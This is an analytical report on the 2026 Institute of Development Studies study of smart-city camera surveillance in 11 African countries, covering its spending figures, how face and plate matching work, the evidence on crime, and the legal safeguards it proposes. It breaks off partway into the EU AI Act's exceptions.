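# Safeguards against digital authoritarianism proposed in the 2026 Institute of Development Studies report on AI surveillance in Africa

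## The report and the surveillance systems it describes

Smart city surveillance is the monitoring of public places through networks of cameras that feed a control centre, where software recognises faces or reads vehicle number plates. Vendors also call it "safe city" technology. Governments say they buy it to fight crime and terrorism and to keep traffic moving. Critics say the cameras record everyone who passes, and that governments can use them to find opponents as easily as criminals. The Institute of Development Studies' *Smart city surveillance in Africa* (2026) examines these networks in 11 countries: Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The report puts known spending at about $2 billion. It concludes that none of the countries had adequate laws to control the cameras, and it recommends safeguards that range from court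 warrants to tighter contracts with suppliers.

### Authors, funding and method

The Institute of Development Studies (IDS) published the report on 12 March 2026. IDS is a research and teaching institute in Brighton, England, and a partner of the University of Sussex. The report's authors belong to the African Digital Rights Network, a group of 50 activists, analysts and academics from 20 African countries, according to the institute's press text in the news agency Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). IDS set up the network and still calls itself the convenor in the press text, but on its project page, *Digital Authoritarianism*, it calls the network an independent initiative.

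Tony Roberts and Wairagala Wakabi edited the report. The institute's own press text, the better authority on the editors, describes Roberts as an independent digital rights researcher and Wakabi as executive director of CIPESA (the Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa), a digital rights organisation in Uganda. *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*, an article in the biometrics trade publication Biometric Update, describes both as IDS research fellows. It also identifies the funder as the Open Society Foundation, the philanthropic body that George Soros founded. The funder and both editors advocate civil liberties, so the report comes from one side of the argument over public cameras.

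The report uses detailed country studies written by researchers who knew each country. The studies cover only the surveillance of public space, chiefly facial recognition and number plate recognition, and exclude phone interception, spyware and social media monitoring. The researchers drew on contracts and public accounts for spending, and judged results from sources including court records. This approach suits a subject on which governments publish little, since local researchers are more likely to know where a contract surfaced. However, the quality of each country's figures depends on what that country discloses, so comparisons between countries are rough.

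The report covers 11 countries and leaves out several others with similar equipment. *China's Smart Cities in Africa*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists Botswana, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Morocco and South Africa among the users of Chinese-backed systems. Guinea's transitional council signed a $56 million agreement on 13 March 2026, the day after the report came out, according to ADF Magazine, which is published by United States Africa Command.

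### How a smart city system works

Governments usually buy the whole system as one package. In *African Governments are Using "Smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent*, an interview that the civil society alliance CIVICUS published in April 2026, Wakabi said the package consists of cameras, software platforms, data analytics, training and continuing technical support. In the typical case that Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) describes, the Chinese company Hikvision supplies the cameras, Huawei or ZTE, also Chinese, supplies the control centre, and a Chinese loan tied to the purchase pays for the system.

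The first component is the camera. Some cameras cover streets or squares, and others are positioned over traffic lanes to read number plates. Mauritius has both kinds. *About Safe City*, from Mauritius Telecom, the state's technology provider, groups the system under four headings: integrated command, public safety monitoring with high-definition cameras and video storage, an "intelligent traffic system" of checkpoints, and cloud data centres. Huawei, the vendor, gives nearly the same list in *Safe Mauritius, the Inspiration for Heaven*.

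Fibre cables or mobile broadband then carry the pictures from the cameras to a data centre. In Mauritius, police terminals also send and receive video over eLTE, Huawei's form of 4G for closed networks. The companies that sell the cameras often built the ordinary mobile network too. Huawei and ZTE account for around 70% of Africa's 4G infrastructure, according to Rest of World's *Africa pours $2 billion into controversial Chinese surveillance tech* (2026).

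Software at the data centre, or sometimes inside the camera, does the matching, which is simple for number plates. The software converts the image into letters and digits, compares them with a watchlist of plates, such as those of stolen cars or wanted people's cars, and logs the plate, place and time. It can log every plate, including those that match nothing, and over some weeks the log becomes a record of where each car has been.

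Faces are harder to match because two pictures of the same face are never identical. The software finds a face in the frame and converts it into a template, a long list of numbers that describes its features. It then computes a similarity score between that template and each one on the watchlist. If a score passes a threshold, the operator gets an alert. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts, so police stop fewer strangers, but the system also misses more of the people they want.

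The size of the watchlist matters as much as the threshold. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons, and the watchlist has 10,000 faces. Each passer-by then has about a 1% chance of setting off a false alert (10,000 divided by 1,000,000), and a camera that sees 5,000 people a day will produce about 50 false alerts daily. Real error rates vary with the software, the light and the quality of the stored photographs, but a list with ten times as many faces will generally produce roughly ten times as many false alerts.

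Specialists call this kind of search identification, or one-to-many matching. A phone uses verification, or one-to-one matching, to check that the person holding it is its owner. Someone being verified usually knows about the check and has asked for something, unlike someone walking past a street camera.

Alerts and live pictures go to the control centre. The Institute of Development Studies' *Safety and regulating risks* describes it as a command room in a data centre from which police and security forces can watch people in public space in real time. Huawei and ZTE call the place where the data streams merge a "city brain". Officers there decide how to respond to an alert, including whether to send a patrol.

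The last component is a link to other records. Facial recognition software can check footage against identity registers, administrative files, driver's licences and telephone records, according to ADF Magazine. A link to a national identity register lets police search for the name of an unknown person in a crowd, whereas a watchlist only lets them look for people they have already listed. Searching a whole register also produces more wrong matches. At the same illustrative rate of one wrong match in a million, a search of 20 million people returns about 20 wrong candidates for every face, and an officer has to choose from the resulting list of suspects. ADF Magazine says the technology can make this link but does not name the countries where police have done so. Wakabi told CIVICUS that governments pair the cameras with biometric identity systems, but did not give a country-by-country account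 either.

Because the system keeps its video, police can run a recording through the software weeks after the event. Wakabi said the authorities in Uganda and Zimbabwe have identified and followed activists and protesters even after the protests ended.

### The figures for money and cameras

The fullest table of spending is in *Nigeria leads Africa's $2.1 billion AI surveillance spending with $470 million investment* (Ozibo, 2026), an article for the Nigerian business site Nairametrics. The last column of the table below shows each country's spending divided by its number of cameras.

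| Country | Known spending (US$ million) | Smart cameras | Spending per camera (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 470 | 10,000 | 47,000 |
| Mauritius | 456 | 4,143 | 110,000 |
| Kenya | 219 | 2,000 | 110,000 |
| Zambia | 210 | 1,600 | 131,000 |
| Uganda | 189 | 5,000 | 38,000 |
| Senegal | 167 | 500 | 334,000 |
| Mozambique | 147 | 450 | 327,000 |
| Egypt | 58 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Zimbabwe | 10 | no figure | |
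| Algeria | no figure | 5,000 | |
| Rwanda | no figure | 849 | |
| Sum of the rows | 1,926 | 35,542 | |

The camera total, 35,542 without Zimbabwe, matches the one Ozibo reports, but the spending total does not. Ozibo and Tech Digest's *Nigeria leads Africa in AI surveillance spending with $470 million outlay* both give at least $2.1 billion, while the nine known figures add up to $1.926 billion. The institute's press text says "at least US$2 billion", which is more cautious. Roberts later told the magazine Jeune Afrique that the researchers had identified "nearly $2 billion" in contracts, which fits the table best. The missing $174 million may be money that the researchers could not assign to a country, or the result of rounding that increased as the figure was repeated.

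The average spending figure has a similar problem. Ozibo quotes the report as putting it at $240 million for each of the countries studied, and ADF Magazine's *Invasive Surveillance Tech Violates Africans' Freedoms* (2026) applies it to all 11. That would make $2.64 billion, far above any published total. Algeria and Rwanda had no spending data, and nine times $240 million is $2.16 billion, close to the headline figure, so the researchers probably divided by nine. However, the nine figures in the table average only $214 million. Leaving out Zimbabwe's $10 million and dividing by eight gives $240 million. Either way, the average describes the countries with substantial known spending, so multiplying it by 11 does not give a valid total.

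The true total is very likely higher than $2 billion. IDS gives four reasons in its press text: governments often keep surveillance spending secret, two countries had no figures, the public accounts of the other nine were incomplete, and the study covered 11 of Africa's 55 countries. The first three reasons affect the total for the 11 countries, while the fourth affects only the total for the continent. Roberts has suggested that the continental market could reach $10 billion. Multiplying $2 billion by five gives the same figure, since the study covered a fifth of Africa's countries. This calculation would overestimate the total if the 11 include most of the big buyers, which seems plausible because Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya are among them.

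Two other accounts misreport the spending. ADF Magazine presents Nigeria's $470 million as a purchase made in 2025, but the press text gives it as spending "to date", and the 11 countries have had their systems for five to ten years. *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026), a note from the international law firm CMS, treats the whole $2 billion as spending on Chinese-built technology. Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries, as Nyabiage reported in *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa* for the South China Morning Post. But South Korean and Russian firms also supplied three countries each and firms from the United Arab Emirates two, according to Ozibo, and six other supplier nations had one customer each. The Chinese share is by far the largest, but its exact size is unknown.

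Spending per camera runs from about $10,000 in Egypt to more than $330,000 in Senegal. Camera prices alone could not explain that gap, so the sums must cover different things, with a control centre, a radio network and years of maintenance in one country's figure and perhaps a single contract in another's. Eight of the ten camera counts are round numbers, and only those for Mauritius (4,143) and Rwanda (849) look like they come from an inventory, so the total of 35,542 is less precise than it appears.

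Ranking countries by total spending also hides how dense the networks are. Nigeria has spent the most, but it has well over 200 million people, so its spending is about $2 per person. Mauritius has spent $456 million for about 1.3 million people, or roughly $350 per person. It has a camera for every 300 or so residents, and a person in Port Louis is far more likely to be on camera today than a person in Lagos.

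### The 2023 complaint about biometrics

An earlier IDS report, *Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa* (Roberts et al., 2023), studied Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia and sorted the technology into five types: internet interception, mobile interception, social media surveillance, safe city systems and biometric identification. It put Nigeria's spending across all types at $2.7 billion or more, a figure IDS publicised in *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens*. This total is not comparable with the 2026 report's figure of $470 million, which covers only cameras in public places.

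In the trade press, Biometric Update's *Surveillance report opts for vague biometrics fear over specificity* complained that the researchers seemed confused about the applications they were describing. It said they had treated Ghana's biometric passports and border checks, and the World Food Programme's use of biometrics, as surveillance without explaining how. The German company Dermalog also objected. Its only project in the report was a $50 million contract to verify bank customers by fingerprint for the Central Bank of Nigeria. Dermalog's head of marketing said the report gave the impression that the company supplied cameras for watching the public, which it does not.

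The critics were right on their main point, that the report blurs the difference between identity verification and surveillance. A fingerprint check at a bank counter is one-to-one verification of a customer who has come to use an account, whereas a street camera searches for people who have not asked for any service. Roberts et al. had said they would not concentrate on technical functionality, which explains the blurring but does not correct it. A news agency article was also partly to blame, because it listed Dermalog, Thales and others as leading suppliers of surveillance technology to Africa, and most of the companies on its list do not appear in the report. Neither side pointed out that a biometric register built for a harmless purpose, such as bank verification, becomes a surveillance tool once someone connects it to the cameras.

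The narrower scope of the 2026 report removes most of the difficulty of deciding what counts as surveillance, since cameras that recognise faces and number plates in public qualify on any definition. However, Ozibo and Tech Digest repeat the count of "smart cameras" without defining the term, and a camera that could support facial recognition may belong to a system where it is not switched on. According to Biometric Update's summary, the 2023 researchers put Zambia's spending on public cameras at $350 million or more, while the 2026 table lists $210 million. Cumulative spending cannot fall, so this unexplained difference means that either the researchers changed what they counted or one of the figures is wrong.

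### Digital authoritarianism

Digital authoritarianism is a government's use of digital technology to monitor, deter or punish opposition and to escape accountability. A government can own surveillance equipment without meeting this definition. *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) updated an index of facial recognition, safe cities, smart policing and automated social media monitoring, and found that 52 of the 97 countries with such tools were liberal or electoral democracies. Whether a government meets the definition depends on whom the police look for and whether anyone can hold them to account.

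The evidence that governments in the 11 countries use these systems for political ends is of mixed strength. Wakabi told CIVICUS that the authorities in Uganda and Zimbabwe use facial recognition to suppress dissent. The claim about Zimbabwe in the press text is weaker, that government critics there fear the technology is aimed at them. In Mozambique the researchers found smart cameras in places where the political opposition is concentrated. This suggests political targeting, but opposition strongholds are often large cities, which get cameras first. Rest of World also cites reports that facial recognition was used against activists in Uganda and during the youth-led protests in Kenya. The researchers found no compelling evidence that the cameras cut crime or terrorism. Together with that finding, these cases make political use a serious concern in several of the 11 countries but do not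 establish it in all of them.

The best-known sentence about the report warns that countries with these systems risk "collapsing into digital authoritarianism" unless they quickly put safeguards in place. This is Biometric Update's paraphrase, from the opening paragraph of its article, and the phrase "digital authoritarianism" does not appear in the institute's press text. The idea is still close to the authors' own view. IDS runs a research project under that name, and ADF Magazine also attributes to the institute the conclusion that the technology facilitates digital authoritarianism. The closest statement from one of the editors is milder. Wakabi told CIVICUS that "without urgent action" the systems will keep expanding and people's rights will keep shrinking.

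### The recommended safeguards

The recommendations have reached the public through press accounts, the institute's press text and Wakabi's interview, mostly in paraphrase.

- A dedicated law that defines who may collect surveillance data and under what conditions: press accounts by Ozibo, Biometric Update and Tech Digest.
- Restrictions on facial recognition and other AI tools: Wakabi's interview with CIVICUS.
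- A court warrant before surveillance begins: press accounts by Ozibo and Tech Digest, and by Biometric Update for "certain kinds of monitoring" only.
- Oversight bodies independent of government, police and judiciary, which publish transparency reports: press account by Ozibo.
- Scrutiny by courts and parliaments: Wakabi's interview with CIVICUS.
- Human rights impact assessments: Wakabi's statement in the press text carried by IPS, and the interview with CIVICUS, where Wakabi specifies independent assessments before a system is introduced.
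- Open procurement: the press text, the interview and Biometric Update.
- Limits on how long technology providers may keep data: press account by Biometric Update.
- Contracts that protect data sovereignty and limit the transfer of data abroad: press account by Biometric Update.
- Redress for people harmed by errors or abuse: press accounts by Biometric Update and Ozibo.
- Stricter controls by exporting states and donors on the sale and financing of the technology: Wakabi's interview with CIVICUS.

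## When public surveillance is legal, necessary and proportionate

The editors base their recommendations on a legal judgement. In the press text that IPS carried, Wakabi said that AI surveillance of public spaces on this scale is not "legal, necessary or proportionate" to the legitimate aim of providing security. Human rights lawyers apply this three-part test when a government intrudes on privacy. A measure is legal if a published law permits it, in terms precise enough for people to foresee when officials may use it. It is necessary if it helps to achieve a legitimate aim and no less intrusive method would do so. It is proportionate if the good it does outweighs the harm to people's rights. A measure must pass all three parts, so a camera system that halved crime would still fail if no law authorised it.

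The editors do not dispute that security is a legitimate aim. In the same press text, Roberts accepted that the public interest can justify digital monitoring of terrorists and the worst criminals. The editors object to recording and analysing everyone else.

### Where the test comes from

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' *Declaration of principles on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information* (2019) contains the regional version of this test for the 11 governments. The Commission monitors states' compliance with the African Charter, the continent's main human rights treaty. Under Principle 9, a state may limit expression or access to information only if the limit is based in law, serves a legitimate aim, and is a necessary and proportionate means to that aim in a democratic society. The permitted aims are protecting other people's rights or reputations, national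 security, public order and public health. The law must be clear, precise, accessible and foreseeable, with independent oversight and a right of appeal to the courts. The need must be "pressing and substantial", and the state must use the least restrictive means.

The Declaration is guidance, not a treaty, although states are supposed to report to the Commission on how they comply with it. It also fits street cameras imperfectly. Principle 9 concerns expression and information, so it applies to cameras only insofar as they deter speech or protest. Principle 41 deals directly with surveillance, but it prohibits "indiscriminate and untargeted" collection only of people's communications, which does not cover filming someone crossing a square. Principles 40 and 42, on privacy and personal information, fit faces and number plates better. However, Principle 42 lists the individual's consent among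 the conditions for processing personal information, which, read literally, would rule out most police records.

Civil society groups and technology experts had written a more detailed version six years earlier, the *International Principles on the Application of Human Rights to Communications Surveillance* (2013). More than 600 organisations and 270,000 individuals have endorsed it, according to Necessary and Proportionate's *13 Principles*, the coalition's own page. The drafters were also writing about communications, but they counted location tracking as part of them and warned about technology that can map everyone present at a demonstration. Two of the 13 principles are especially relevant to cameras. Necessity requires the state to prove that it needs the surveillance, and adequacy requires that the surveillance be capable of achieving the specific aim the state gives for it.

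The drafters argued that long and systematic monitoring reveals far more than any single sighting, in response to the common objection that nobody has privacy in the street, where any passer-by can see them. They cited Justice Samuel Alito's opinion in *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case about a GPS tracker that police had put on a car. Alito thought that people can expect others to notice their movements on public roads for a short time, but that for most offences long-term tracking goes beyond what they expect. A number plate log that covers months of journeys is much more like GPS tracking than like being seen by a police officer on a street corner.

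Roberts, Mohamed Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Surveillance Law in Africa*, an earlier IDS study, drew nine principles from these two texts and a third, a draft legal instrument that experts produced in 2018 under the UN Special Rapporteur on privacy. They used the nine to assess the law in Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Sudan:

- **Competent judicial authority:** a judge who understands digital technology and human rights decides on each request for surveillance.
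- **Legality:** the law names the agencies that may carry out surveillance, sets its limits, and makes all other surveillance a crime.
- **Legitimate aim:** the law closely defines the permitted aims, such as preventing terrorism or crimes that carry ten or more years in prison.
- **Reasonable grounds:** the judge checks that the threat is serious and that surveillance will probably produce the evidence to remove it.
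- **Necessity:** the judge checks that no less invasive method is available.
- **Proportionality:** the judge checks that the scope and duration match the evidence needed.
- **Notification:** the authorities tell the person at the earliest appropriate time, so that he or she can appeal.
- **Transparency:** the authorities publish the number of requests, the grounds and the approvals every year.
- **Independent oversight:** a body separate from the investigators, the executive and the judiciary reviews the whole process.

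This list assumes that police start with a suspect and then ask to watch that person. Roberts and colleagues wrote that an application should name the person or premises, and that surveillance should be limited to them. A smart city system records everyone first and looks for suspects afterwards. A search of the recordings could meet the nine principles, but it is hard to see how recording everyone could.

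The list also leaves out adequacy as a separate principle, even though much of the editors' case in 2026 is that the cameras have not been shown to work. Under the nine principles, that point has to be raised as part of reasonable grounds, where the judge considers whether the surveillance is likely to produce anything useful.

### The premise that the law is inadequate

The editors base their argument on five claims: the law is inadequate, there is no compelling evidence that surveillance has reduced crime or terrorism, footage has led to few prosecutions, some buyers of the systems face little threat, and governments use the systems against critics.

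Wakabi told CIVICUS that none of the 11 countries has a legal framework capable of balancing security against fundamental rights. This is a judgement about the quality of their laws, though the 2021 study supports it for Egypt, where Roberts and colleagues found no requirement for court approval, reasonable suspicion or a test of necessity. Biometric Update reported more narrowly that almost all of the countries lack dedicated legislation on public cameras, facial recognition or AI, which can be checked against their statutes.

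This is the best-supported of the five premises, and it alone would be enough to show that the systems fail the test, which requires a clear legal basis. It is also the easiest for a government to make untrue. A parliament could give the surveillance a legal basis by passing a precise law that lets the police match every face in the capital. The editors would then have to rely on the other four premises.

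### The governments' case and the evidence on crime

Several of the 11 governments face serious threats. Nigeria has fought the jihadist group Boko Haram since 2009 and has a severe problem with kidnapping for ransom. Al-Shabaab, a Somali group, has killed many people at a shopping centre and a university in Kenya, and insurgents have fought in northern Mozambique since 2017. *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023), from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, attributes African governments' purchases of this technology to such local threats, gaps in infrastructure, and the availability and affordability of Chinese systems. According to CSIS, governments also get traffic management, energy-efficient buildings, and waste and water systems from smart city projects. Another argument is that a control centre lets a small police force watch many junctions in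 a city that has outgrown it. Mutuma (2025), in *Protecting human rights amid the rise of artificial intelligence surveillance in Africa*, cites an estimate that at least 14 African states have begun smart policing or safe city initiatives.

These aims do not all justify the same equipment. A city can count vehicles without storing their plates, and it can fine drivers who run red lights while storing only those drivers' plates. Neither task needs facial recognition. In a kidnapping, however, a log of plates could show within minutes which road the car took. Necessity therefore has to be judged separately for each function, and a government that buys the whole package to manage traffic has justified only a small part of it.

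The researchers found no compelling evidence that the cameras reduce crime or terrorism. Roberts gave the reason in remarks to Jeune Afrique that ADF Magazine reported: "in no country have we observed any effort to measure their effectiveness". The lack of evidence therefore does not show that the cameras are ineffective. To show that, someone would have to compare places with and without them, find almost no difference, and have enough data to rule out a worthwhile benefit. Under the *International Principles*, the missing evidence still counts against governments, because they carry the burden of proof.

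Better evidence exists for other parts of the world. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh, Farrington and colleagues, 2019) combined 76 evaluations from 40 years of research. Each had to measure crime before and after the cameras went up, in the area with cameras and in a comparison area without them. The table gives the main results as reported in the College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* (2015, updated 2021), a summary for British police.

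| Setting or offence | Evaluations | Crime in areas with cameras, relative to areas without |
|---|---|---|
| All settings and offences | 76 | 13% lower |
| Car parks | 8 | 37% lower |
| Residential areas | 16 | 12% lower |
| Town and city centres | 33 | no significant difference |
| Drug offences | 6 | 20% lower |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | 14% lower |
| Property crime | 22 | 14% lower |
| Violent crime | 29 | no significant difference |

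The overall figure comes from a ratio of 1.14. If two areas each start with 100 crimes a month and the area without cameras stays at 100, this ratio means that the area with cameras falls to about 88 (100 divided by 1.14). Gaffney, Jolliffe and White (2023), in *CCTV Toolkit technical report*, converted the same ratio by another method and got a fall of 10.1%. The College judged the review systematic enough to rule out most forms of bias, but Gaffney and colleagues scored it "low" on a standard checklist, partly because Piza and colleagues had not assessed the risk of bias in the individual studies.

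The 29 evaluations do not show that cameras reduce violent crime, but they do not rule out a useful reduction either. The ratio for violent crime was 1.05, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.95 to 1.16, which corresponds to anything from a rise of about 5% to a fall of about 14%.

The effect of cameras on crime also depends on how they are used. According to the College of Policing, crime fell by 15% where staff watched the pictures live, but schemes without live monitoring had no significant effect. Cameras alone also had no significant effect, while schemes that added several other measures, such as better lighting and fencing, cut crime by 34%. A study of 13 English projects, summarised by Gaffney and colleagues, found that some control rooms had no direct line to the police, so operators who saw a crime could only ring the public emergency number, where their calls got no priority.

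The review is a weak guide to Lagos or Kampala. The College names nine countries where the research took place, none of them in Africa, and 58 of the 76 evaluations came from Britain and the United States. Neither summary gives a separate result for facial recognition or number plate reading. Piza and colleagues also required at least 20 crimes in each area, which in practice excludes terrorist attacks and most kidnappings because they are too rare. The strongest part of the case for using cameras against kidnappers is that they could help police solve a crime after it has happened, but the College notes that the review did not examine this.

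Cameras work best against theft in car parks, but much of that theft would fall below the ten-year sentence that Roberts and colleagues gave as an example of serious crime. Violence meets that standard more often, but the evidence that cameras help against it is weak. A government that accepted the IDS principles therefore could not justify permanent facial recognition by citing a drop in car theft.

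Governments usually install surveillance cameras district by district, so they could help show whether the cameras reduce crime by publishing crime figures for districts that have them and for similar districts that are still waiting.

### Prosecutions and the level of threat

There is less evidence for the claim that footage has led to few prosecutions, which CMS repeats without giving any numbers. Useful figures would show how often police asked for footage, how often prosecutors used it, how many of those cases ended in conviction, and what the conviction rate was before the cameras were installed. Some courts would struggle to produce these figures. In Zambia, the judiciary was still rolling out digital case filing and electronic records in July 2026, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI use in Zambia's criminal justice system*.

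Even a reliable count of prosecutions would be hard to interpret. A low number could mean that the cameras are useless, that the police never ask for the footage, that the courts are slow, or that the cameras deter crime and leave fewer cases to prosecute. The premise adds a little to the case against the systems, mainly because a government with many successful prosecutions would have good reason to publicize them.

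The editors also argue that some countries, such as Zambia and Senegal, have bought far more surveillance than their security problems could justify. According to the press text, these two countries have "no terrorist threat or serious crime challenges". Wakabi told CIVICUS only that their terrorism threats are "relatively low", which is easier to defend. Senegal borders Mali, where jihadist groups have fought the state for more than a decade, and no country is free of serious crime.

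The milder version is still a fair point about proportionality. If the threat is small, surveillance can achieve little against it but still intrudes just as much on everyone who passes a camera. Senegal's known spending of $167 million does look hard to explain by terrorism, but traffic, ordinary crime or an attractive loan could explain it, so the low threat undermines only one justification. The researchers' broader claim that surveillance in many of the 11 countries far exceeds the threat would need some measure of both, which the public accounts of the report do not give.

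### Reported use against critics

Monitoring political opponents because they are opponents is not a legitimate aim, so a government that does it fails the test before anyone weighs benefits against harms. IDS researchers said that governments "frequently" repurposed surveillance systems to monitor and repress opposition and peaceful dissent, according to the South China Morning Post.

The evidence is strongest for Uganda, where Wakabi works and where other sources are consistent with Wakabi's statement to CIVICUS. The Observer, a Ugandan newspaper, describes a report on the $126 million Huawei project in Kampala, which linked 1,800 cameras with facial recognition to a national police command centre. According to the report, officials use deliberately vague laws on national security and terrorism to justify constant surveillance, particularly of human rights defenders, journalists and the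 opposition. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Uganda* (2026) describes a violent crackdown on opponents, journalists and protesters during 2025 and a significant expansion of state surveillance.

This makes political use of the Kampala cameras likely, but a documented case with a name, a date and a camera is missing. Neither Wakabi's interview nor the press text identifies a protester whom police traced through a face match. Some of the Ugandan material also concerns tools that don't rely on street cameras, such as spyware. The Sunrise, another Ugandan paper, quotes a man named Mugume who received a warning from Apple about spyware on his phone.

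There is less evidence for Zimbabwe, where it consists of Wakabi's statement and critics' fears, and for Mozambique, where it consists only of the cameras' location, which Wakabi qualified with "reportedly". Comparing camera locations with population, crime and election results would show whether politics explains the pattern better than city size does. In Kenya, Amnesty International reported that the authorities used technology to monitor and target protesters in 2024 and 2025, according to African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression*, but "technology" covers phones and social media as well as cameras. ADF Magazine also describes the Republic of the Congo, which is outside the 11 countries. Cameras spread through its two largest cities in the same period that police arrested opposition figures and journalists, but this does not establish that the cameras led to the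 arrests.

### The chilling effect

Surveillance can also harm people the police never look for. It has a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech or protest for fear of being identified. Wakabi told CIVICUS that activists and journalists have become less willing to attend protests for fear of later arrest, and that civil society organisations report more anxiety among members and partners. Shinn (2026), in *Chinese Artificial Intelligence Surveillance in 11 African Countries*, a short summary of the report, extends the effect to ordinary citizens. In Uganda, the campaign group Unwanted Witness has likewise argued that merely believing they are being watched can silence people.

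These accounts come from people close to the activists and are credible, but none measures how much surveillance deters people from protesting. That would be hard to measure because there is no record of who stays at home out of fear. In Uganda, where the police use violence against protesters, it would also be hard to separate the fear of cameras from the fear of being beaten or jailed. A survey could ask people in similar districts, with and without cameras, whether they would attend a lawful march, and then tell half of them that the police use facial recognition there.

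Cameras are supposed to deter theft by making thieves think they are more likely to be caught, and they would deter protest in the same way. A government that claims cameras deter theft therefore cannot easily deny that they deter protest. But the editors doubt that cameras reduce crime, so they have to explain why cameras would reduce protest. One possible explanation is that protesters have more reason than thieves to expect a follow-up. Police may ignore a stolen phone, while a government that feels threatened by a march will assign officers to review the footage. This explanation is plausible for Uganda but much less so for a country where the police leave peaceful marches alone.

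### A kidnapping suspect and a protest square

The test is easier to apply to a particular use of the cameras than to a whole national programme. Suppose a gang abducts a child in Lagos, and a witness describes the car and recognises one of the men. The police ask a judge for permission to search for that plate and that face on the main roads out of the city for 48 hours. Kidnapping is a serious crime, the witness provides reasonable grounds, and the child could die if the police used slower methods. The search is also limited to one suspect and has an end date. If a law permits such searches, this one should pass, and it is the kind of targeted surveillance that Roberts accepts. The police could start before the judge rules, because the *International Principles on the Application of Human Rights to Communications Surveillance* allow approval afterwards when someone's life is in imminent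 danger, though not merely because a suspect might flee.

Thousands of strangers are still affected, because the software has to examine every face to find one. The intrusion on them is slight if the system immediately discards each face that does not match. A watchlist with a single face also produces few false matches. At an illustrative rate of one error per million comparisons, 1,000 cameras that each see 5,000 people a day would raise about five false alerts a day in total.

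The principles are harder to apply when police want to search yesterday's footage, which exists only if the cameras were recording everyone before there was a suspect. On a strict reading, that recording was untargeted, so neither it nor the search should be allowed. A more practical reading would allow the recording if the footage is deleted within days and can be searched only with a judge's approval. The editors' public statements do not settle which reading is right. Wakabi calls recording people's faces without consent an interference with privacy, but an interference can still be lawful if it meets the test of legality, necessity and proportionality.

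Suppose the police install permanent cameras on a square where people hold demonstrations, and compare every face with the national identity register. Public order is a legitimate aim, and parliament could pass a law authorising the scheme, but it would still be unnecessary and disproportionate. The police have no suspect, no evidence of a planned crime and no end date. They have less intrusive options, such as sending officers to the square or seeking a warrant for footage after a violent offence. The scheme would also produce a list of people who took part in a political event, and a few arrests for vandalism would not outweigh the harm to everyone who attended.

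The government's best reply is that somebody might attack the crowd. If the police have intelligence about a particular attacker, they can ask a judge to let them look for that person on that day, a search much like the one for the kidnapper. But violence is possible at every large gathering, including football matches and markets, so accepting that general possibility as a reason would justify face matching almost everywhere.

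Switching off live matching would not fully solve the problem on the square. If the cameras keep recording, officers can run the footage through the software later, and the people there cannot know whether officers will do this.

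## Dedicated laws on cameras and facial recognition

The first safeguard in the IDS report is a statute on public cameras. Such a law should decide, for example, whether police may run last week's footage of a demonstration through facial recognition software. According to Biometric Update, the law must define permissible uses, and Wakabi told CIVICUS that it should restrict facial recognition. Neither account gives more detail, and the details matter because a statute can give the police new powers as easily as it can limit the ones they already use.

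### What the law has to settle

Such a law first defines who may run the cameras. Police forces, city councils, traffic agencies, intelligence services and private companies all run them, and the supplier's engineers may have access for maintenance. *The City Surveillance State*, Michael Kwet's briefing on Johannesburg for the South African Institute of International Affairs, found that the city was considering feeds from two universities, from drones that banks provide, and from Vumacam, a company that planned a network of more than 100,000 cameras. If a law covered only the police, a company like Vumacam could match faces itself and pass the results to them. The principle of legality in the 2021 IDS study would close that gap by making surveillance a crime for anyone the law does not authorise.

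The law then has to list the permitted purposes for each function separately. Counting vehicles, reading plates and matching faces intrude on people to very different degrees, so permission for one should not extend to the others. According to CMS, Yosr Jouini, who wrote the Algeria section of the IDS report, observed that systems introduced as smart city projects frequently became the main tools of the security forces. A clause that allowed cameras "for public safety and urban management" would not prevent that change in use. If the law allowed plate reading only to find stolen vehicles, an officer who used it to follow a journalist's car would be breaking the law.

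The safest law also lists the databases that police may search and forbids all other links, because each new link lets police learn more about a passer-by from the same camera. Without such a list, the control room will have access by default to any register the government builds later. The law can also distinguish a single search from a permanent connection. Looking up the owner of one car seen near a murder concerns one event, whereas connecting the whole licence register to the live feed makes every driver identifiable all day.

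Watchlists need the tightest wording, since an officer who can add any face can follow anyone. The law should settle:

- which people may go on a list, such as missing people, escaped prisoners and suspects in named offences;
- what evidence an officer needs before adding someone;
- which senior officer approves the entry and answers for it;
- when the entry expires.

A category such as "person of interest" would defeat the purpose, because it describes only an officer's opinion. Expiry dates also keep the list short, which reduces false alerts.

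Some uses should be banned outright. Using facial recognition and the national identity register to identify everyone at a demonstration should be banned because it is disproportionate. So should software that sorts faces by supposed ethnicity or political opinion. A ban is easier to enforce than a permit system because an inspector can prove the offence by finding the function installed, without having to establish why somebody used it.

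In its 2021 press release on surveillance law, the Institute of Development Studies reported that its researchers wanted governments to define penalties for unlawful surveillance. Fining a police force is a weak punishment because taxpayers pay the fine and the officer who ordered the search loses nothing. Dismissing or prosecuting the people responsible would deter more. Judges could also refuse to hear evidence from unlawful searches, but this would only discourage searches meant to produce evidence for court. It would not deter an intelligence officer who only wants to know who attended a meeting.

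### The European Union's rules on live facial recognition

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, answers most of these questions for one use of the cameras. Its Article 5, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, bans the use of "real-time remote biometric identification" in public places for law enforcement. In plain terms, police may not match the faces of passers-by against a database as they walk past. The Act leaves room for three exceptions, each only where the use is strictly necessary:

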